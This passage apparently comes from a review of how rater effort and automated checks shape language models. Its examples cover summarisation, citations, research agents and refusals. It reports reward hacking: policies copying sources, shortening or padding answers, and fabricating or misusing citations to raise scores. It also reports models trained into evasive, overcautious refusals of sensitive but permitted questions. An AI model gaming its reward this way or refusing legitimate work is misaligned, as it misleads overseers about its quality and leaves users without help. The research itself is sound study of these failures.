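The researchers also worked much more closely with the raters. In paid training, new raters learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed wording that would confuse a reader who had only the summary. They then read the post and recorded which summary was better and how confident they were. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and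 dismissed the weakest raters.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the project and paid them by the hour, which removed one reason to hurry, although new raters still had to meet a minimum speed. The raters spent thousands of hours making about 65,000 comparisons, so each comparison took about two minutes or more on average.

The raters' judgments came much closer to the researchers' than in 2019, when raters had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other. In one set of comparisons between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

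The summaries no longer consisted mostly of whole copied sentences, but human feedback had a mixed effect on copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured overlap as the percentage of a summary's word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the source. This measure also counts partial copying, so the figures aren't comparable with the 2019 ones. All the models below trained only on Reddit posts.

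| Model | Overlap, Reddit | Overlap, news |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after human feedback | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, after human feedback | 46.0% | 51.2% |

Human feedback made the smaller model copy more and the larger model copy less. We would expect this if copying is mainly a way for weak models to avoid errors. But each figure describes a single model, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

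The project also recorded how often people preferred whichever of two summaries copied more. For Reddit summaries by the small supervised model, raters preferred the one that copied more 58% of the time, and the researchers did so 62% of the time. The researchers probably didn't choose this way because they were in a hurry. Raters preferred the one that copied more 56% of the time for the large supervised model, and 53% of the time after human feedback. A mild preference for copying can evidently come from careful judgment when the summaries are unreliable, and it weakens as they improve.

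### Which change deserves the credit

Several other things changed at the same time as the training of raters, so it is unclear how much that training did to end wholesale copying. The models were larger. Raters chose between two summaries instead of four. The researchers trained only on Reddit posts, partly because copying already works so well on news. They also started from a supervised model, whereas the 2019 model that copied most had started from plain GPT-2.

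The supervised start has the best evidence. In 2019, a supervised model trained further with human feedback copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, even though the labelling process was the same poorly monitored one. Something about the supervised start therefore largely prevented copying before anyone improved the raters' training. It is unclear what, because GPT-2 and the supervised model copied at broadly similar rates before human feedback. Feedback then multiplied the odds of copying on Reddit by about 64 for GPT-2 and by about 2 for the supervised model.

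The case for better rater training rests on the agreement figures and the quality of the summaries. In 2019, raters preferred the copying model to the supervised model fine-tuned with human feedback on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. Starting from a supervised model had kept the policy from copying but hadn't changed what raters liked. The trained raters, by contrast, rated copied openings on Reddit poorly. Separating the effect of the raters from that of the model would require training a large supervised model with hurried raters, or a small unsupervised one with careful raters, and Stiennon and colleagues did neither.

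Careful raters also tended to favour longer summaries, which could distort training, and the models came to write summaries of nearly the maximum length. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit references 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. The researchers wanted to extend the method to answers that people can't easily evaluate, and suggested giving raters AI tools. This idea later led to model-written critiques.

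### Summaries that only have to be consistent

An automated test can check a summary against its source far more cheaply than a person can. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. The policy's reward was the classifier's log-probability that the summary followed from the article, minus a penalty for drifting from a supervised model.

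Roit and colleagues chose this design partly because human feedback is expensive to collect for each new task. They also chose a classifier that reads the article and summary once, over slower methods that generate questions about a summary and compare the answers with the article. The classifier doesn't check whether a summary includes the important points, so a policy could raise its score by copying from the article or by saying less. The researchers watched for both.

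They trained mainly on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. With a weak drift penalty, the share of summaries that passed the classifier's test rose from 64% to 95%. The average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. The share of the summary's words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied stretches remained very short. The summaries therefore mainly became shorter, with only slightly more copying.

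To see what the model was removing, the researchers examined 60 summaries whose classifier verdict had changed during training, usually from fail to pass. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail such as a time, place or reason, so the summary could no longer get that detail wrong. In 13 it had used a vaguer phrase, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

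Human raters nevertheless thought the summaries had improved. They compared 100 summaries from each model, and the share they judged to contain only supported information rose from 27% to 57%. The share they thought captured the important information rose from 62% to 78%, and the share they considered concise rose from 35% to 61%. The shorter summaries had mostly lost details that were wrong or unimportant. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, fared worse. Here too, the weaker model relied more on the easy way to score well, and its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. The researchers regarded this as a way of cheating the reward.

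The gap between 95% on the classifier's test and 57% from human raters shows that the classifier accepted many unsupported statements. Most errors that people found in the best model's summaries were small additions, such as a name, number or job title that wasn't in the article. Further training on the same reward couldn't remove errors that the classifier didn't detect.

### Copying returns in 2026

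More recent work has found strong copying with current models, in answers that draw on retrieved documents. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, gave models a question and several passages, and rewarded them for the share of sentences in the answer that an automatic checker judged the passages to support. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a test. If s_c is the share of copied sentences that pass, s_a the share of self-written sentences that pass, and ρ the proportion of an answer that is copied, the average reward is

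R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Pham and colleagues also report that human raters found support for 98.1% of the copied sentences in one set of answers and 87.8% of the sentences the model wrote itself. At those rates, an answer would score 87.8% on average if none of its sentences were copied, about 93% if half were, and 98.1% if all were. A model can therefore gain about ten points by copying, without getting any better at writing accurate sentences.

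The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. On one set of questions, training raised the reward from 87 to 99, while the copied share of the text rose from 39% to 73% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers also became less useful, since they contained 27.6% of the expected short answers, down from 45.5%.

The obvious remedies replaced copying with other problems. With a drift penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals rose from 6% to 15% of answers, and the answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty for copying reduced the copied share to 12%, but the model declined to answer 65% of the questions. Like Roit and colleagues' classifier, the checker did not account for what an answer left out.

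These results bear on the 2019 dispute because the checker was a program that tested copied and self-written sentences in the same way, with no shortcut for copies. Copying spread because the reward measured only support, and copying was the surest way to provide it. Heavy copying can therefore arise without hurried raters, simply because copying is the easiest way to be accurate, which was Ziegler and colleagues' first explanation. That explanation doesn't account for the 2019 raters' rejection of human summaries on Reddit, so both explanations may be partly right.

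Pham and colleagues' remedy is to give credit only to sentences that the model didn't copy, that say more than the question already did, and that the passages support. The training method also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median change was a 38% lower error rate in self-written sentences and 46% more supported ones per answer. Copying and refusals both fell. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good overall as those from before training. Human judges preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the originals in 12, with the rest tied.

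One limitation of the method is that its test for copying compares strings of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as original. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer and refusing would have been better. And readers sometimes want copied text, for instance in a legal search where the exact wording matters.

### Summaries without emotion

Preference training may also make summaries blander. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on Reddit posts and news articles. They report that the summaries' sentiment scores, assigned by a classifier, had 30–40% lower variance after RLHF than after supervised training alone. Three people also compared 50 pairs of summaries and rated the RLHF versions as more neutral, at 2.1 on average against 3.4. *Multilingual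 Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) describes a similar loss of emotion in summaries that largely keep the facts.

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the drift penalty. They estimate that it accounts for 82% of the negative pressure on emotional words, and their results show less variance as the penalty gets stronger:

| Training | β | Variance of sentiment |
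|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 0.210 |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 |

This explanation conflicts with how the penalty works. The penalty pulls the policy toward the supervised model, which wrote the most emotionally varied summaries. A larger β should therefore bring the variance closer to 0.210, but in the table it moves further away. Only the reward pushes the policy away from the supervised model's style, so the reward seems a more likely cause, and Krasitskii and colleagues concede that it may contribute. Their claim that extractive summaries preserve emotion better is also puzzling, because their table gives those summaries a lower variance than abstractive ones, 0.142 against 0.208. The human ratings suggest that the effect is real, but they come from a small test and don't identify the cause.

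The effort of checking could be part of the explanation. A rater can quickly confirm that a man lost his job, but has to weigh the whole post to decide whether "devastated" describes him fairly. A rater in a hurry might prefer the summary without that word. Krasitskii and colleagues didn't test this, and their paper has no data on how raters responded to emotional wording or how long they took.

Fiction is a useful comparison because a story has no source text for a rater to check it against. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) examined how models continued stories from *The New Yorker*. A classifier labeled about 41% of the human writers' sentences as emotional, but only about 24% of those by models that had completed post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Continuations by OLMo models had less emotional content and more neutral narration at the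 end of those stages. The difficulty of checking a summary against its source can't explain this, so at least some of the blandness in summaries probably has another cause.

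## Citations: answers that look supported

A summary comes with its source text, so a rater with enough time can compare the two. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such text, so checking an answer may mean researching the subject from scratch. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this by having the model supply the sources. They trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages from the pages, and write a paragraph-length answer citing them. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

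They chose this design because raters can judge whether a passage supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. Truth is very hard to judge when a claim is technical, subjective or vague. It is also easier to write a procedure for judging support that different raters will apply in the same way. But support is a good substitute for truth only if the passages are reliable and represent the evidence fairly.

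### How WebGPT's raters worked

For each comparison, a contractor read two answers and their references. In the full procedure, the contractor rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, compared the answers on several criteria, and then decided which was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. The instructions gave the most weight to avoiding unsupported information, ahead of answering the question. Contractors did not have to do their own research.

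A comparison took about ten minutes on average, roughly five times as long as in OpenAI's earlier summarization project, so the 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours. OpenAI paid contractors by the hour, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. For most of the project, they had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they only had to give a final verdict, which was the only part used in training. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

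The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those that people had written using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations and hired new raters, so the raters did not prefer the system's answers merely because they looked well sourced.

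Nakano and colleagues nevertheless warned that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence. A rater who sees only the chosen passages cannot tell what the model left out without doing the independent research that the design was supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers saw early signs of the problem when the model accepted assumptions built into questions. In an example they picked to show a failure, they asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, and the model replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". They did not measure how often cherry-picking occurred or whether optimizing for the raters' verdicts increased it.

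Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made checking even easier. Their system, GopherCite, accompanied each answer with a quotation from a web page, and the software could force the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters could then judge the evidence without opening the page. They marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Answers passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set from ELI5. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

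On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, GopherCite sometimes found real quotations for false answers. Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true." The system quoted from whatever pages the search engine returned, without assessing their reliability. The training also did not ensure that the quoted passage was the model's actual reason for its answer.

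### What readers reward

WebGPT's contractors had detailed instructions and ten minutes for each comparison, but the people Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied in *Search Arena* had neither. Between March and May 2025, visitors to a public website asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or advice.

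To find out which features went with winning, the researchers added them to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + c × (A's lead on the feature)

The leads are on a normalized scale, so their coefficients can be compared. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.21, so answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, read the cited pages and labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer with a one-unit lead in either kind would win an otherwise even contest about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

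These figures are correlations, and credulity is only one possible explanation. Answers that make more claims usually have more citations of every kind, and users also preferred longer answers. The "irrelevant" citations included cases in which a claim went only slightly beyond what the page said, which even a careful reader could miss. Someone looking for a laptop may also find a link to a review useful even if the review doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

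Expert readers seem to be more discriminating about citations. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar website they built for questions about scientific literature. Its first raters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raises the chance of winning to 54%, and a one-unit lead in irrelevant or contradicting ones lowers it to 46%. The number of citations barely mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039.

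Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these researchers' comparisons, adjusting for each answer's length and amount of unique content and allowing the effects to vary between subjects and between pairs of models. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, but rose by 1.8 points when its lead in citation diversity grew by one standard deviation.

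Diversity here means the entropy of the cited sources:

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers twice each. The second answer has twice as many citations but no more sources. Because the analysis holds diversity fixed, the fall of 3.5 points is largely a penalty for repetition. Adding a new paper would normally raise both the count and the diversity, and these have opposite effects. This may be why Zhao and colleagues, who did not separate the two, found a small positive effect of citation count in votes from the same site.

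Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from the ResearchQA dataset, made by 31 annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them. They also penalized answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, a fault a rater can spot without opening any of the sources.

### Model judges that cannot open the sources

Developers often use language models as raters because experts are expensive. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four open models, one of which, Skywork, had been trained specifically to judge answers. The models saw the answers but could not look up the sources. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a lead of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning.

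| Rater | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. A model can easily measure diversity by counting the distinct names in brackets, without access to the papers. A policy trained on these verdicts could raise its score by spreading its citations over more papers, relevant or not.

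A second experiment, on the ResearchQA answers, tested more directly what the models could detect. The researchers changed one answer's reference list but not its text. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the model judges less likely to prefer that answer, by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that links led to the wrong papers, lowered that preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for only two of the four models. Anyone who clicked on a link would have noticed the swap at once. Plausible but wrong past years lowered the judges' preference more than impossible future years did, so the judges were not checking the years against real records either.

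### Why the human studies disagree

Several differences between Search Arena and SciArena could explain their results. SciArena's researchers knew the subjects and could consult the cited papers, which made checking easier. They also judged answers to scholarly questions, where a citation that fails to support its sentence is plainly a fault. Both answers in each SciArena comparison drew on the same 30 retrieved passages, and the site stripped out most formatting, which left fewer superficial differences to sway a vote. Search Arena's labels for supporting and irrelevant citations also came from only about 800 conversations.

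If the effort of checking is what matters, the same readers should be better at telling supported answers from unsupported ones when they are shown the relevant passage than when they have to find it in a long document. Neither study compared these two conditions. Raters who had access to a source also may not have opened it.

Both studies observed preferences without training a model on them. Hou and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn such a pattern whatever its cause. Suppose a reward model gave 0.29 points for a supporting citation, 0.27 for an irrelevant one and nothing for an answer without citations. By the first section's formula, with a drift penalty β of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the irrelevant citation over no citation by about 15. It would multiply the odds of the supporting citation over the irrelevant one by only 1.2, so the policy would learn to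 cite but with little pressure to cite accurately.

### Invented references after training

The extreme case is a reference to a work that doesn't exist, which seems as good as a real one to a rater who never looks it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared versions of three open models saved at successive stages of training. The versions answered 900 questions about American case law, scientific literature and medicine, and Naboulsi used databases and a language model with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

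On questions about real but little-known works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 5% before post-training to 57% at the end. Supervised training, in which the models learned to imitate example answers, multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 10. The next stage, which used preferences between answers, brought the odds to about 17 times their original level, and the final stage added nothing. Learning to imitate answers therefore seems to matter more than learning from preferences. The starting models also had few opportunities to fabricate because they rarely cited anything. One gave citations in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version.

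Naboulsi also varied the prompt while keeping the models the same. When the question asked for at least two citations, the trained models' fabrication rate rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate of 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The size of the effect depends on how the checking errors are corrected. Under the procedure fixed in advance, the rate with citations requested was 57% instead of 74%.

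A program that scored answers only on superficial features of their citations scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's in 86% of pairs, mainly because it had more citations. This suggests what a rater who never checked citations would reward, but it doesn't show what the models' actual raters rewarded. A model asked for two references may invent them simply because it is following instructions. Naboulsi predicted that training would increase fabrication most on questions about little-known works, but it did not. He answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven", since settling it would require changing the reward during training.

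### Rewarding the evidence

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, did change the reward, although they studied weak evidence, not invented references. They trained research agents, models that search the web over many steps. Developers usually train such agents on complicated questions with short answers and reward them only for a correct final answer. The final answer is easy to check, but an agent can reach it by following a few of the clues and guessing the rest.

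Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), also scores the evidence. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements with the names left blank. Suppose a question asks for a film whose director studied at the same university as the winner of a certain prize. The statements might be:

1. Person P won the prize.
2. P studied at university U.
3. Director D studied at U.
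4. D directed film F.

When the agent has answered, another model judges its response in two steps, and the software then traces the connections:

- **Names.** The judge checks whether the response gives a name for every blank. A statement with a missing name earns nothing.
- **Support.** The judge reads what the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, up to a limit of 20 pages, and decides whether this material fully supports each completed statement.
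- **Connection.** Starting from the final answer, the software follows the names that supported statements share. Only statements it can reach in this way count.

Suppose the agent names everything, but its pages support only statements 1, 2 and 4. Statement 4 links the film to the director, but statement 3, which would link the director to the university, has no support, so the software cannot reach statements 1 and 2. The agent gets credit for one statement out of four, whereas a simple count would have given it three.

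The full reward for a correct answer is

0.7 + 0.3 × (share of statements credited / highest share among the attempts at that question)

If another attempt earned credit for all four statements, this agent would score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775. A wrong answer scores 0, however good its citations are.

Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with a reward for the final answer alone, starting from the same supervised model with 30 billion parameters. The first three columns of the table show averages over questions that all the agents solved, with about ten statements per question. The last column shows accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, when the agents had room for long searches.

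| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported | Statements credited | BrowseComp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 20.5% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 18.9% |
| Reward for answer and evidence | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 24.8% |

Agents rewarded only for the final answer came to give less evidence for it, and adding a reward for evidence reversed this. The agents had the same starting point and training questions, so the difference in reward probably caused the change. This result is stronger evidence than the preference studies provide, but the experiment changed what the judge checked, not how much effort checking took.

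When the researchers removed the connection step from the training of a smaller agent, its BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. The agent had learned to find names that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer. The 20-page limit prevents the agent from citing so many pages that some are bound to contain support.

CaRR still leaves a lot unchecked. The judge considers all the cited pages together, so it doesn't penalize irrelevant pages within the limit or citations attached to the wrong sentence. It also doesn't assess whether a page is reliable or whether other pages contradict it, so the cherry-picking that worried WebGPT's designers remains possible. Claims that aren't among the statements aren't checked against evidence. The researchers tested the judge on only ten responses. It was right about support for 95% of the statements, but those responses came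 from the supervised model, before any agent had trained against the judge.

The method needs a question that breaks into statements and has one correct answer. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, trained agents to write long reports, which usually have no single correct answer. They first gathered documents on a topic, then wrote both the question and the grading criteria from them. Meeting the criteria accounts for 50% of the reward, the quality of citations for individual claims for 20%, the format for 20%, and adequate use of the search tools for 10%. Because these parts are added together, a report that misses the main point can still earn credit for citing its claims well. CaRR prevents this by giving wrong answers no reward.

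Neither reward establishes whether the agent used the evidence it cites. An agent could settle on an answer and then look for a page that supports it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) tries to address this by adding a reward that depends on what happens when the evidence is altered. It also separates whether a citation is correctly formatted from whether it is consistent with the evidence, and gives no citation reward to an agent that answers without using tools.

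### How often real tools' citations hold up

Measuring citation quality takes more than one number. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of possible accurate citations that the answer includes, counting one for every case where one of its sources supports one of its statements. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and ten accurate citations were possible, so its accuracy is 57% and its thoroughness is 40%. If the answer had only one citation and it was accurate, its accuracy would be 100% and its thoroughness 10%, so a reward for accuracy alone would encourage models to cite less.

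Citation accuracy varies widely among commercial tools. On the hundred research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), it ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Google's Gemini gave by far the largest number of useful citations, 111 per report, and scored highest for comprehensiveness, but its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity, an AI search service. These figures are for 2025 products. On a newer set of tasks from real Perplexity use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

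Such scores can be too high if they leave out citations whose URLs don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that between 3% and 13% of the URLs cited by leading commercial systems were fabricated. If 10% of a tool's citations had fabricated URLs and 90% of the rest were accurate, only 81% of all its citations would be accurate.

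*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested whether the links in research reports from 14 models worked, whether the linked pages were on the right topic, and whether they supported the facts. A reader can do the first two checks quickly, but the third requires reading the page. The models consistently did well on the first two tests and worst on the third. When they searched more, their factual accuracy fell while the other two scores stayed stable. Training that rewards what raters can check quickly would produce this pattern, but we would also expect it if finding a relevant page is easier than understanding it. The comparison does not show which explanation is right.

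A rater who checks one citation in an answer learns little about the others. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used a language model to assess the citations AI agents gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. In that assessment, 13% of citations to publications and 20% of citations to registered clinical trials pointed to the wrong source. A further 28% of citations gave only partial support. Among the answers that contained a wrong citation but still passed the benchmark's test for grounding in evidence, 73% also contained a citation that supported the answer. If one citation in five is wrong, a rater who opens one at random will miss the error 80% of the time.

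Even an accurate citation doesn't make a claim true. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) therefore require separate verdicts on whether the original source supports each claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. Better evidence found elsewhere doesn't count in favor of the original citation.

AI systems can also overstate the relevance of a relevant paper. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined answers about whether earlier papers had already addressed a research question. In one test, the researchers supplied the papers, and six AI systems made 38 claims that a paper came close to addressing the question. Independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked the claims themselves, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the systems could have caught many of their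 own exaggerations if prompted to check.

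## Factual answers: hedging, vagueness and refusal

When a chatbot answers from memory without citing sources, the rater has to find evidence for every claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that paying a person to check one long answer costs $4. At the median wage in the survey from the first section, $4 pays for 16 minutes of work, about three times as long as some of those workers had for a task. A rater who distrusts unchecked claims will probably prefer answers with fewer of them, so training might teach models to say less.

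Instead of answering plainly, a model asked for the capital of Mauritania can state its uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"), give a vague or trivial answer ("a city in West Africa"), or decline to answer. Training affects these behaviours differently, and raters who don't check facts seem to discourage stated uncertainty.

### Refusals that count as harmless

The best-known case of a model that learned to refuse comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected two sets of labels from raters who chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. For helpfulness, raters picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which training treated as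 the worse one.

Early in Bai and colleagues' research, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. Some recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A policy could probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and giving a reply like "I can't answer that". The researchers would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. But the labels contained few examples of this. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn raters rarely saw a harmful request handled well.

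The raters were asked only about harm, so even a doctor with unlimited time would call "I can't answer that" harmless. The preference for refusals therefore passes the first section's test for a separate cause, since it would exist even if checking were effortless. The effort of checking could also have favoured refusals, because a rater can see at once that a refusal contains nothing dangerous, while a careful reply about mixing two medicines takes longer to read and may require medical training to judge. Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained mainly on one set of labels (helpfulness or harmlessness) did much worse than chance at predicting the other, which would be expected if the harmlessness labels often favoured unhelpful replies. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

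Anthropic also changed its instructions to raters in its next project. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The researchers attribute this to raters rewarding evasiveness, though they say that asking raters to choose the more harmful reply may have contributed. They told new raters to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent reply when two were similarly harmless. Under these instructions, an assistant trained on the old labels received lower harmlessness ratings in the later stages of its training, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

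The new instructions applied only to tests that compared models, and the human labels used for training did not change. To train a less evasive assistant, the researchers replaced the human harmlessness labels with choices made by a language model following 16 written principles. They also started from a model trained on its own revised replies. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", but the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the new labels rather than the new starting point. With too much training, the assistant adopted another easy formula, adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most harmful requests.

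When raters judge general quality instead of harm, refusals do badly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other error, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Agreement among the people marking errors was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hosking and colleagues point out that a refusal is easy to spot, whereas checking facts takes much more effort. The low agreement may partly explain the small effect of factual errors, because unreliable marks would predict the ratings poorly even if raters cared about facts.

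Refusals are equally easy to recognize in both settings, which makes the training signal strong. Whether that signal encourages or discourages refusal depends on what raters are asked. The same is true of automated rewards. For instance, Pham and colleagues' model came to decline most questions once its reward penalized copying.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To reward accuracy without paying people to check it, researchers use programs that calculate an answer's factual precision, which is the fraction of its claims that evidence supports. A language model splits the answer into separate claims. The program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each one, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

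Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was. One answer says only that she was a person, had a job, lived in Europe, and that people have heard of her. Another makes ten claims, including her birthplace, her two Nobel Prizes and the elements she discovered, but gets the year of one prize wrong. The trivial answer has a precision of 100% and the informative one 90%, so a policy trained on precision would learn to give the trivial answer.

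The program checked these claims correctly, but the score is misleading because it ignores what an answer leaves out. Measuring omissions takes much more work than checking claims because it requires a list of all the relevant facts. Chen and colleagues explain that such lists are so hard to compile that most of these methods can't reliably count omissions.

A policy can raise its score under this formula by omitting doubtful claims or by adding safe ones. Adding a claim that has a probability p of being supported changes the expected precision to (F + p)/(T + 1), which is higher than F/T only when p is greater than F/T. At a precision of 90%, the policy therefore does better to omit a claim that is 85% likely to be right. Each omission raises the average for the remaining claims, so more of them can fall below it and be omitted, until only the safest are left. The policy can also keep its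 doubtful claims and add trivial truths. Adding 20 of these to an answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 would raise its precision from 67% to 80%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how much such padding can raise scores for factual precision. They fine-tuned Mistral, with seven billion parameters, and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts, then scored the biographies with FActScore, a widely used measure of precision.

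| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 could outscore a normal biography by Mistral just by stating obvious facts. It did badly when it relied on repetition, possibly because a model has to produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it.

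The last column shows the effect of Core, a filter that Jiang and colleagues add before the claims are checked. They first list statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". Each claim in the answer then gets a weight of −log p, where p is its estimated probability given those statements, so a claim with a probability of 99% gets 0.01 and one with 1% gets 4.6. Core keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another, and it drops any claim that follows from the listed statements.

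Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to pad answers, so the experiment shows that a policy could exploit the score, but not that ordinary training would lead it to do so. Core also does not solve the problem of omissions, since an answer with only one true and surprising fact would still have a precision of 100%.

### Training on factual precision

Chen and colleagues did train on such a score. They used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama and a checker called VeriScore, which searches Google for evidence. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, too slow for a method that scores thousands of answers during training. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on a cluster of graphics chips.

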